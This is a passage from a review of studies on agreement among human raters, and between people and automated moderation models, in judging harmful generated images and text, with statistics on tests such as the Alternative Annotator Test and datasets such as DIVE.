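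Raters who have to pick one answer may be unsure of it, even when a clear majority agrees. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using five language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers tested different assumptions about how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic".

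Guerdan and colleagues found that the best AI judge can depend on how many raters who had to pick one answer would also have accepted the other. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people to allow or block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small only 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. Sonnet agreed with the majority vote more often in both cases. The study didn't measure the true percentage. Adding a "maybe" option would record some of this doubt. In the study's simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters for 30% of items.

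### Testing whether a model can replace a person

None of these statistics comes with a rule for deciding when a model is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their test checks whether the model matches a group of people at least as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For yes-or-no labels on images, it works as follows:

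1. Leave out one person. For each image, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of images on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
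4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The third step uses a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{(\rho_h - \rho_f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of images and s is the standard deviation of the difference across them. Suppose that on 100 images the model does better than the left-out person on 8, worse on 12, and equally well on 80. Then ρ_f is 0.88, ρ_h is 0.92 and s is about 0.45. The model wins if ε is 0.15, which makes t about −2.5, but not if ε is 0.1, which makes t about −1.3.

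The result can depend on ε, a margin that lets a model win while doing slightly worse than the person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, partly because experts cost more. This rule is questionable for harmful images, because mistakes often matter most in the categories that need experts, such as weapons instructions. The researchers do say that the choice can also take into account how serious mistakes would be.

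When harm is rare, the basic test can pass a useless model. If a person flags 20 of 1,000 images and a model flags none, the person can beat the model on at most those 20, so ρ_h − ρ_f is at most 0.02. That is well within any of the suggested allowances, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose weighting images with the rarer label more heavily, so that harmful and harmless images count equally. But at 2% prevalence, 100 randomly chosen images would include only about two harmful ones, so a tester would have to add more harmful images for the weighted result to be informative.

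The test also favours the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority label gets a perfect score. It would do so even if it always overruled the one person who recognised a hate symbol. They suggest giving more weight to raters from minority groups, or to items that a single person flags. They also warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with careless raters, so testers should publish how well the human raters agreed with each other.

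Passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on features related to colour, but the models struggled with shape. A model that rates harmful images would likewise need a separate test for each category of harm.

Omar and colleagues, who include Calderon and Dror, developed a version for projects in which different people rate different images. Their AltRA-Test draws three human ratings for each image, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the images. The model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of models that were more accurate than the people passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

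Alpha also makes the new test better suited to rare harm. If three people agreed perfectly on which 20 of 1,000 images were harmful, replacing one of them with a model that flags nothing would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49, and the model would fail.

The AltRA-Test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with human raters, and a model that passes when compared with all raters can fail when compared with a subgroup. When Omar and colleagues applied the test to safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but three of them failed when compared only with Latinx raters.

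A pass also means little when human raters barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

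## How much do people disagree about harmful images?

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found a reliability of 0.24 among 637 people rating generated images, just above Omar and colleagues' minimum of 0.2. The researchers deliberately picked images that had divided earlier raters, so the figure doesn't apply to other images, on which people agree far more.

### DIVE: 1,000 contested images

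The study's dataset, DIVE, consists of 1,000 generated images, each paired with its prompt. They come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts, such as "Beautiful secretary", that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Of the pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent. Five policy raters, people trained to apply a written policy, had already labelled every pair safe, unsafe or unsure.

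For DIVE, the researchers recruited members of the public in the United States and United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They recruited about the same number of people for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Each pair received an average of about 32 ratings, from people in 20 to 30 of the groups.

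To find divisive images, Rastogi and colleagues selected pairs from each topic, starting with those on which raters were most evenly split and ending with those that everyone had called unsafe.

| Policy raters who voted "unsafe" | Whole pool (5,219 pairs) | DIVE (1,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| 1 of 5 | 8.6% | 22.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
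| 5 of 5 | 44.2% | 5.5% |

This choice greatly affects measured agreement. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, Fleiss' kappa for the policy raters is about 0.79 across the whole pool and 0.29 on the pairs in DIVE. Both figures use the same labels, so the whole drop comes from the mix of images. The public's kappa of 0.24 therefore describes disagreement over hard cases. The 0.79 isn't a general figure either, because every image in the pool had been submitted as unsafe.

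Giakoumoglou and colleagues used more explicit images and more similar raters than DIVE did, and found kappas from 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the type of harm. They instructed a language model to write vulgar, graphic prompts for some images and made others, nearly all harmless, from ordinary news captions. This mix probably contains fewer borderline images than DIVE. Their eight raters all had a Greek cultural background and used written descriptions of each grade on a four-point scale, whereas DIVE's raters gave their own opinions on a five-point scale. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much of the gap in agreement each difference explains.

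Agreement was also high in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), where people judged whether to withhold short chunks of generated video. Fleiss' kappa for that decision was 0.86. Krippendorff's alpha for severity was lower, at 0.74, though the two statistics are not strictly comparable.

### How much does a rater's background matter?

In DIVE, women found the images more harmful than men did, and Black raters found them more harmful than White raters did. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score for harm to oneself was 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men. It was 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters, with the other ethnic groups in between.

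The table shows roughly how often a random member of the first group would give a higher score than a random member of the second, with a tie counting as half. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z (18 to 27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 ratings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The difference between the age groups is trivial. The differences by gender and ethnicity are modest, and they shrink when people estimate how others would react.

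People who share a gender, an age range or an ethnicity barely agree more than people in general. Reliability within these broad groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, against 0.24 for everyone. Some narrower groups agreed more, such as Black raters from Gen Z, whose reliability was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Latinx raters aged 44 and over agreed less with each other (0.20) than with everyone else (0.24). Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for differing viewpoints, which overstates these results, because most of the disagreement in DIVE is between people of the same background.

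Modest differences can still change a verdict when only a few people rate each image. Safety tests often average three to five ratings per image, so the researchers simulated panels of five. For each pair, they randomly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone outside it, and repeated this 100 times. They then counted the pairs that one panel flagged and the other passed in at least half the runs.

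In each category of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that panels of men passed, while women also flagged most of the pairs that men flagged. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that the other raters passed, or about 5% to 6% of the bias images. White panels passed 17 bias pairs that the others flagged. Age made little difference for explicit and violent images, but Gen Z panels flagged more bias.

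The counts by ethnicity are less reliable than 100 runs might suggest. Each pair has about 32 ratings, so each of the five ethnic groups supplies only about six on average, and a group's simulated panels contain mostly the same people in every run. Some of those 24 to 28 pairs may reflect the opinions of six individuals rather than those of their group. The comparison of women and men is more reliable because each side has about 16 ratings.

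### Policy raters, classifiers and the public

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by Google researchers, also compared the public with the policy raters. It used the same 1,000 pairs and the same ratings, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the other.

For about 25% of the images in the 2024 paper, most policy raters chose "safe" while the public chose "unsafe". The gap was widest for bias. One woman objected to a picture of a secretary because secretaries need not be women and because the pose was stereotypically provocative. For some violent images, policy raters were stricter than the public.

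When all five policy raters had voted "safe" on a pair, White men from Gen Z mostly agreed, but South Asian women from Gen X gave many of these pairs higher harm scores.

An earlier Google dataset of chatbot conversations, DICES, showed the opposite pattern overall: experts called more of the material unsafe than the public did. Rastogi and colleagues don't explain the reversal, though they note that a picture can be interpreted in more ways than a sentence. For example, a viewer may think a man in a picture is of another ethnicity when the words "Asian man" would have made his ethnicity clear.

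How the researchers combined the public's ratings probably widened the gap. They took the higher of each person's two scores, then used the most common result as the label for the pair. A rater who saw no harm personally but thought others might be offended therefore counted as seeing harm. In their comments, White women referred to other people's reactions more often than the other groups of women compared. The researchers warn that this habit may exaggerate how harmful an image is. On average, only about 15 of the 32 raters had the score that became the label.

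The 2025 paper adds two automated raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. A majority of policy raters flagged 24% of the pairs, LlavaGuard flagged 34%, and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 25%. Despite these similar totals, they disagreed a good deal about which images to flag.

| Type of harm | Pairs | All three passed | All three flagged | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) | 127 (28%) |
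| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) | 134 (45%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) | 142 (57%) |
| All | 1,000 | 509 (51%) | 88 (9%) | 403 (40%) |

If the three raters had flagged pairs at random at those rates, they would have unanimously passed 38% of the pairs and unanimously flagged 2%. Fleiss' kappa for the three is about 0.33.

The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 agree most often about bias, because they pass most of those images. But all three also missed a large share of the bias images that the public considered harmful. All three missed fewer on explicit images. The policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violent images than on bias, but ShieldGemma 2 did not.

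Rastogi and colleagues suggest that both human and automated safety checks have blind spots for bias. That is plausible, but a "miss" in this comparison is a disagreement with public opinion, not necessarily a mistake. A policy rater who passes a picture that the policy permits is correct, and any fault lies in the policy. The researchers also had no demographic data on the policy raters, so they can't tell whether training or background caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who checks a model only against policy raters won't discover the gap.

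### Police staff, forensic analysts and moderators

Professionals also disagree, even where the law defines the harm. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, asked an experienced researcher and four employees of a UK police force to classify images from a closed case as illegal or not illegal. Each pair of raters had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common.

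Pairs of coders gave the same answer for 87% to 95% of the images, but their kappas ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Only four of the ten pairs reached 0.61, the level the researchers considered acceptable. The raw percentages were inflated because most of the images were not illegal. Both coders in a pair agreed on only 30% to 60% of the images that at least one of them called illegal.

In focus groups, the police employees said much of the difficulty came from teenagers, who can look like young adults, and from pictures with an unclear purpose, such as family beach photographs. One said she had begun to classify more images as illegal than in an earlier session and didn't know why.

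None of the four police employees sorted such images in their regular jobs. For *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) therefore studied five forensic analysts who do so every day. The analysts assigned 99 files to the three severity categories in UK law, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Experience probably helped, but the task was also easier. The head of the unit had selected the files to cover a range of ages and severity, and the analysts placed nearly all of them in one of the illegal categories, so there was little room to disagree about whether an image was illegal, as the police employees had.

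The analysts were much less consistent about age. Their intraclass correlation was 0.63; this measure of agreement between numerical ratings also reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four to five years apart. One analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7 years for the same set of images. A gap of that size can decide whether an image of a teenager is illegal, though it doesn't matter legally for a toddler.

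All five also found it harder to judge the age of boys and of children who weren't White. One thought this might be from lack of practice, since most of the victims they see are White girls. OpenAI's classifier for abuse images also had lower recall on images tagged as Black.

The best figures on agreement among moderators of online platforms concern text. *Venire* (2024) describes two studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed comments from large discussion forums. They disagreed with one another on 23% of comments in one study (a kappa of 0.46) and on 13% in the other. Their answers differed from what had happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time.

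Trained policy raters may be more accurate, at least when they flag something. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments that policy raters had labelled. They doubted at most 2% of the labels for each kind of violation, but thought 8 of the 100 comments labelled as harmless might break a rule. The researchers may have been wrong about some of those eight, because they had no training as policy raters and couldn't see the surrounding conversation.

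Appeals also provide evidence of moderators' errors. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Independent dispute bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, as eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports.

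Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and the totals mix images with text and human decisions with automated ones. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that reversals can still set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 images, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform restores 60 images. Then at least 60 of the 10,000 removals, or 0.6%, were wrong. The 30% reversal rate among appeals doesn't show that 30% of all removals were wrong.

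If fewer people appeal, the minimum is still true but less informative. It becomes false if the second reviewer restores images that broke the rules. If both reviewers misread the policy in the same way, an appeal won't reveal their mistake.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may eventually yield better figures. Platforms should report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation every year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). But an error rate for automated systems alone doesn't show whether human moderators would have done better.

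### Carelessness, unclear rules and different values

Raters can disagree because someone made a mistake, because the policy is unclear, or because they hold different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that each cause needs a different remedy. Training and quality checks reduce mistakes, and clearer wording makes a policy less ambiguous. Neither will make people with different values agree, so the developer has to decide how to take their views into account.

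Some disagreements are easy to recognise as mistakes. In the 2021 study of forensic analysts, four of the five analysts put one image in the most severe category and the fifth put it in the least severe. Kloess and colleagues looked at the image again and concluded that the fifth had probably made a coding error.

Time pressure makes such slips more likely. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. That leaves 36 to 48 seconds per item in an eight-hour day.

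Other mistakes are hard to tell from sincere opinions. DIVE gave each rater five plainly harmless images as attention checks, and looked more closely at anyone who finished in under 20 minutes or chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. That last check catches people who click without looking, but also people who sincerely find few images harmful. DIVE reviewed each case by hand before discarding anyone's ratings.

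Misunderstood instructions can produce disagreement that looks like a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a short set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters consistently flagged conversations in which the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing the request. The researchers attribute the second pattern to the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

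Image policies have similar gaps. The forensic analysts complained that the law doesn't clearly define "erotic posing". Detailed rules cause other problems. Song and colleagues told their human raters to follow the written policy and ignore their personal preferences, and they attribute some of the remaining errors to small clauses that change the correct answer.

A policy can also support two opposite verdicts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), vision-language models applied one written policy to the same posts, and when they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). Overall, they preferred one model's choice of supporting passages in 51% of the disagreements.

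Written rules reduce disagreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judged Arabic Facebook posts about the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Their kappa was 0.37 when they gave their own opinion on whether a post should stay up and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards. The posts were text, not images, and 0.52 still leaves plenty of disagreement, but the comparison is useful because both kinds of judgment come from the same study.

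Differences in values appear when groups disagree consistently. In the chatbot data, college-educated raters flagged a reply that suggested tea for a cough, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while raters with less education considered it safe. DIVE's results on bias probably also reflect differences in values, at least in part.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and different values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. When Wang and colleagues replaced "in a suggestive way" with an angle between the legs, they removed an ambiguity but also decided which poses to allow.

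Nobody can yet tell how much of the disagreement in DIVE comes from each of these causes. Its raters saw each image only once, so the data don't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. Showing each rater a few of the images again some days later would give a rough estimate.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

For some purposes, disagreement between raters is a fault to remove. Kloess and colleagues consider it vital that two analysts classify the same image in the same way. In the UK, images in a more serious category bring a longer sentence, and the sentence shouldn't depend on which analyst classified the image. Similarly, a company that promises its users consistent rules needs consistent ratings. If disagreement is treated as a fault, a majority vote is a sensible way to cancel out individual mistakes.

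Other researchers want to preserve disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes CrowdTruth, a framework whose proponents argue that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material, which a single label hides. The paper's own study, on the safety of AI in mental health, attributes disagreement among experts to their different professional principles rather than their demographics.

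A majority vote can also hide a minority's consistent view. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had distinctive rules for identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained only on the majority's labels would get no information about those groups' objections.

Which side is right depends on what the raters were asked. The police employees had to apply a law, and an image can't be both legal and illegal, so when they disagreed, some of them were wrong. DIVE's raters gave their own opinions, so it makes little sense to call the minority's answers errors. Developers make a mistake when they use one kind of rating for the other purpose, for instance by treating a policy rater's judgment as proof that nobody will find an image offensive.

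A developer who preserves disagreement must still decide how to use it. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each underrepresented group's distinctive rules to those of the majority, so that an objection from any of these groups is enough to flag an item. This protects minorities from harms that others overlook, but it can only make a system stricter. If one group objected to every picture of a same-sex couple, the system would flag all such pictures.

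Publishing the individual votes along with the final label is a more modest step, and it takes almost no extra work once the ratings exist. It lets readers tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one. Policy raters split three to two on 8% of the pairs in the Adversarial Nibbler pool and on 30% of those in DIVE, again counting "unsure" as not unsafe. On each of those pairs, one changed vote could have reversed the reference label.

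## How closely do models agree with people?

Automated raters agree with people fairly well about gore, less well about nudity and self-harm, and often no better than chance about hate and stereotypes. People also agree less with each other about hate and stereotypes, but the drop is much smaller. Most published tests use small or older models. Newer models often do better but still miss many images that people recognise as harmful.

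### Three moderation tools and 1,500 generated images

The fullest comparison by type of harm comes from Giakoumoglou and colleagues. They used images from five open image generators, 250 for each of five kinds of harmful prompt and 250 for harmless prompts. At least four of the eight raters graded each image for every type of harm, and an average grade of "mild" or above counted as harmful. The researchers then ran three moderation tools on the images at a threshold of 0.5.

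Of the three, only Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a vision-language model that answers in text. OpenAI's moderation service also accepts images and text, but it returns a fixed list of scores. Amazon Rekognition is an image classifier with its own list of labels. Each cell below gives precision, recall and AUC, in that order.

| Type of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 93% / 69% / 0.94 | 94% / 63% / 0.81 | 59% / 37% / 0.79 |
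| Sexual | 98% / 30% / 0.92 | 65% / 71% / 0.83 | 10% / 20% / 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 93% / 15% / 0.95 | 17% / 65% / 0.71 | 9% / 59% / 0.68 |
| Hate | 3% / 4% / 0.49 | 100% / 7% / 0.53 | 22% / 56% / 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5% / 8% / 0.47 | 0% / 0% / 0.49 | 10% / 32% / 0.46 |

These percentages can be converted back to image counts, which give a kappa for each tool against the human label. The third column shows how well the people agreed with each other.

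| Type of harm | Harmful images | Kappa among people | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 516 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Sexual | 184 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Self-harm | 94 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Hate | 234 | 0.61 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Stereotypes | 183 | 0.62 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The comparison with people is rough and probably favours the tools. Each tool is compared with the average of several people's ratings, which evens out individual errors, while the human kappa compares individuals with each other. The human kappa may also count disagreements between grades, such as mild and moderate, that a yes-or-no comparison leaves out.

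On violence, the agreement between OpenAI's service and people is reasonably close to the agreement among people. On self-harm, people agree with each other almost as well as they do on violence, but no tool's agreement with people is above 0.24.

ShieldGemma 2 did no better than chance on sexual images when Giakoumoglou's team tested it, but in Google's own test it had a recall of 90% and a precision of 88%. Google's images may have been easier, or Giakoumoglou's team may have set the model up differently. Either way, a developer can't assume that a vendor's figures will hold for images from another generator.

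### Why OpenAI's service misses most sexual images

OpenAI's service usually scores sexual images higher than non-sexual ones (AUC 0.92), but it scores most sexual images below the 0.5 threshold. It flagged 57 images as sexual, 56 of them correctly, and missed the other 128 sexual images.

Some of these misses come from differing definitions. The raters graded images such as a suggestive pose without nudity as "mild", and the service flagged only one of the 60 mild images. OpenAI may not intend its sexual category to cover such images. But the service also missed 69 of the 124 images that people graded moderate or extreme, so mild images account for fewer than half of the misses.

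A lower threshold would probably catch many of those 69. The area under the service's precision-recall curve is 0.77, compared with 0.54 for Rekognition. Rekognition catches more sexual images at the default setting because more of its scores exceed 0.5, but about a third of its flags are wrong. A developer who compared the two tools only at their default thresholds might therefore choose Rekognition, even though it ranks images less well.

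### Tools without the right category

All three tools have an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49 for stereotypes, so changing the threshold wouldn't help. The AUCs are this low mainly because the developers didn't build the tools to detect stereotypes. ShieldGemma 2 and OpenAI's service have no image category for stereotypes or hate, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each tool's highest score in any category.

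That score shows whether an image looks harmful in some other way. A caricature without blood or nudity scores low, and a bloody scene without a stereotype scores high. OpenAI's service flagged about 288 images on this combined score, and only 15 of them showed stereotypes. Picking 288 images at random would have found about 35. (The total of 288 is odd, because the service flagged about 379 images for violence alone. The combined score must have left out some categories.)

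Rekognition flagged none of the stereotyped images, and its confidence interval was narrow, at 0.49 to 0.50. The researchers take the narrow interval as evidence of a fundamental failure to detect stereotypes, but a tool with no relevant label would also produce one, because it would give nearly every image the same score. The result is a good reason not to rely on these products to catch stereotypes, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could recognise one if asked.

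Results for hate varied slightly more. Rekognition can recognise some hate symbols, and it was right about all 16 images it flagged, but it missed the other 218 hateful images. ShieldGemma 2 caught 56% of the hateful images but flagged 585 images in total, 39% of the whole set.

The researchers probably had to score Rekognition and ShieldGemma 2 on self-harm using a broader category, which would explain why so many of the flags were wrong. Rekognition's figures for self-harm and violence both fit the same 349 flagged images, and ShieldGemma 2's figures for self-harm, hate and stereotypes all fit the same 585. OpenAI's service does have a self-harm category for images, and it had by far the best AUC.

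### Mild and severe images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time counting "mild" images as safe. The difference between the two sets of results shows how many images each tool caught at each level of severity.

| Type of harm | OpenAI: mild | OpenAI: moderate or extreme | Rekognition: mild | Rekognition: moderate or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1 of 60 (2%) | 55 of 124 (44%) | 29 of 60 (48%) | 101 of 124 (81%) |
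| Violence and gore | 14 of 82 (17%) | 340 of 434 (78%) | 12 of 82 (15%) | 315 of 434 (73%) |
| Self-harm | 2 of 33 (6%) | 12 of 61 (20%) | 21 of 33 (64%) | 40 of 61 (66%) |

Both tools catch severe violence much more often than mild violence, so their recall depends on how severe the test images are. Either tool would score higher on a set made up mostly of extreme gore than on ordinary images. Rekognition's flat result for self-harm is what one would expect if its flags were responding to violence rather than self-harm.

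Stereotypes were an exception to this pattern. When only the moderate and extreme images counted as harmful, AUC stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 for all three tools, so they failed to separate even plainly demeaning images from the rest.

People also find large differences in severity easier to judge than small ones. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used human judgments to check the five-level severity grades in a large safety dataset. Three people each compared 500 pairs of examples, choosing the riskier one in each pair or calling a tie. Their choices were consistent with the dataset's order in 89.2% of cases, or in 94.2% when the grades were at least two levels apart. These figures overstate agreement because ties always counted as consistent.

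### A small vision-language model with a written rubric

A general vision-language model doesn't need a built-in category, because a tester can describe the harm in the prompt. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They wrote a rubric for each of eight types of harm, with four possible answers:

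- "Not relevant" means that the image contains nothing related to the type of harm.
- "Safe" means that related content is present but harmless, such as a clothed person under the nudity rubric.
- "Partial" means that the harm is weak or ambiguous.
- "Full" means that the image clearly shows the harm.

Twenty volunteers sorted 400 generated images into the same four classes. The researchers kept the 328 images with at least three votes and used the majority vote as the reference label. The model matched this label on 62.2% of images. When "safe" and "partial" counted as one class, agreement rose to 82.6%.

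| Type of harm | Exact agreement | "Safe" and "partial" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 36 of 43 (84%) | 40 of 43 (93%) |
| Violence | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Illegal activity | 26 of 43 (60%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |
| Self-harm | 24 of 39 (62%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Disturbing | 24 of 39 (62%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Hate | 24 of 42 (57%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| Shocking | 22 of 42 (52%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
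| Harassment | 18 of 40 (45%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Each category has only about 40 images, so each figure could easily be ten points off, and the order in the middle of the table means little. But the gap between sexual images and harassment is large enough to take seriously.

The result for hate is much better than the near-chance results of the three moderation tools. The studies used different images and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the difference supports the view that the tools failed on hate largely because they weren't set up to detect it.

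The 82.6% is high partly because it includes 79 images that the model correctly called "not relevant", which is usually an easy decision. In a safety test, the rater's main job is to tell whether an image is a full violation, and the model did worse at that. It found 32 of the 34 full violations, but it also gave that label to 53 other images. When the ratings are reduced to full violation or not, its kappa is about 0.46.

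Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. The model received the full rubric, while the volunteers read a one-paragraph summary of it. The rubric includes rules a person might not think of, for example that a cartoon style doesn't make violence less severe. If the summary left such rules out, the volunteers and the model were applying slightly different policies.

Kil and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MJ-Bench, an existing benchmark in which a model scores two images for safety and the safer one should score higher. When the model gave the images different scores, it scored the safer one higher 94.7% of the time, but it gave equal scores to more than half of the 672 pairs.

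### What a single percentage can hide

Some studies report only one agreement figure for all types of harm. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a classifier to label more than 80,000 generated images. To choose one, they had two people label a random sample of 400 as safe or unsafe. The two agreed well (kappa 0.79) and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then compared three classifiers with this consensus:

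- Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed on 59.0% of the images.
- A classifier from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, agreed on 73.5%.
- OpenAI's moderation service agreed on 89.2%.

The 89.2% for OpenAI's service is consistent with its low recall in the larger study. On Giakoumoglou and colleagues' images, the service missed 70% of the sexual images but still agreed with people about sexual content 91% of the time, because most of the images weren't sexual. Without the number of unsafe images among the 400, a reader can't tell whether the service also missed many of those.

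Distorted images may also have raised agreement. In a separate test with 50 complex prompts, Leng and colleagues found that one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, produced distorted images about 80% of the time when the prompt was unsafe. OpenAI's service labelled 99.4% of these distorted images as safe, and most people would probably do the same. If the sample of 400 contained many such images, the classifiers could have matched people's labels on them without recognising any harm. A "not relevant" class like the one in the Qwen3-VL test would separate at least some of these images from the rest.

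The agreement rate in *ShieldCLIP* (2026) is easier to interpret. Three people judged each of 1,000 generated images and its caption, and their majority view matched the automatic labels on 81% of the images and 86% of the captions. Half of the images were automatically labelled safe and half unsafe, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa for the images is about 0.62.

### Larger and newer models

So far, few studies have compared the large commercial models of 2026 with people on generated images. In Song and colleagues' test of changing policies, the best of these models was right 74% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Two other studies cover sexual content and a less obvious kind of harm.

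*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines images that are harmful because of what someone can do with them, such as a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow, a fabricated record that supports a false claim, or a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines. These images may contain no blood, nudity or hate symbols. The paper uses 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images in the same formats.

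| Rater | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, with the prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0% |

The specialised safety models scored low partly because their developers trained them mainly to find overtly harmful content, and a fake invoice may not break any of the rules they learned. GPT-5.4 also missed more than a third of the images, even though the policy in its prompt covered all ten areas of risk in the test. A more structured set of questions raised its recall to 90.8%, so it could recognise most of the harm when the questions directed it to look.

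Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it also saw the prompts that produced them. The prompt often makes clear what a document or diagram is for. This suggests that a rater used to test a generator should see the prompt too, though it might then flag harmless images because of the request behind them. Llama Guard 4 did not make that mistake on any of the 200 harmless images in this test.

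Zhu and colleagues also had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, score images from 1 to 5 on how fully each one carried out the harmful request and how usable it was for that purpose. On 300 images, the average of the three models was close to the average of three people, with a correlation of at least 0.89 and a typical difference of 0.20 to 0.35 points.

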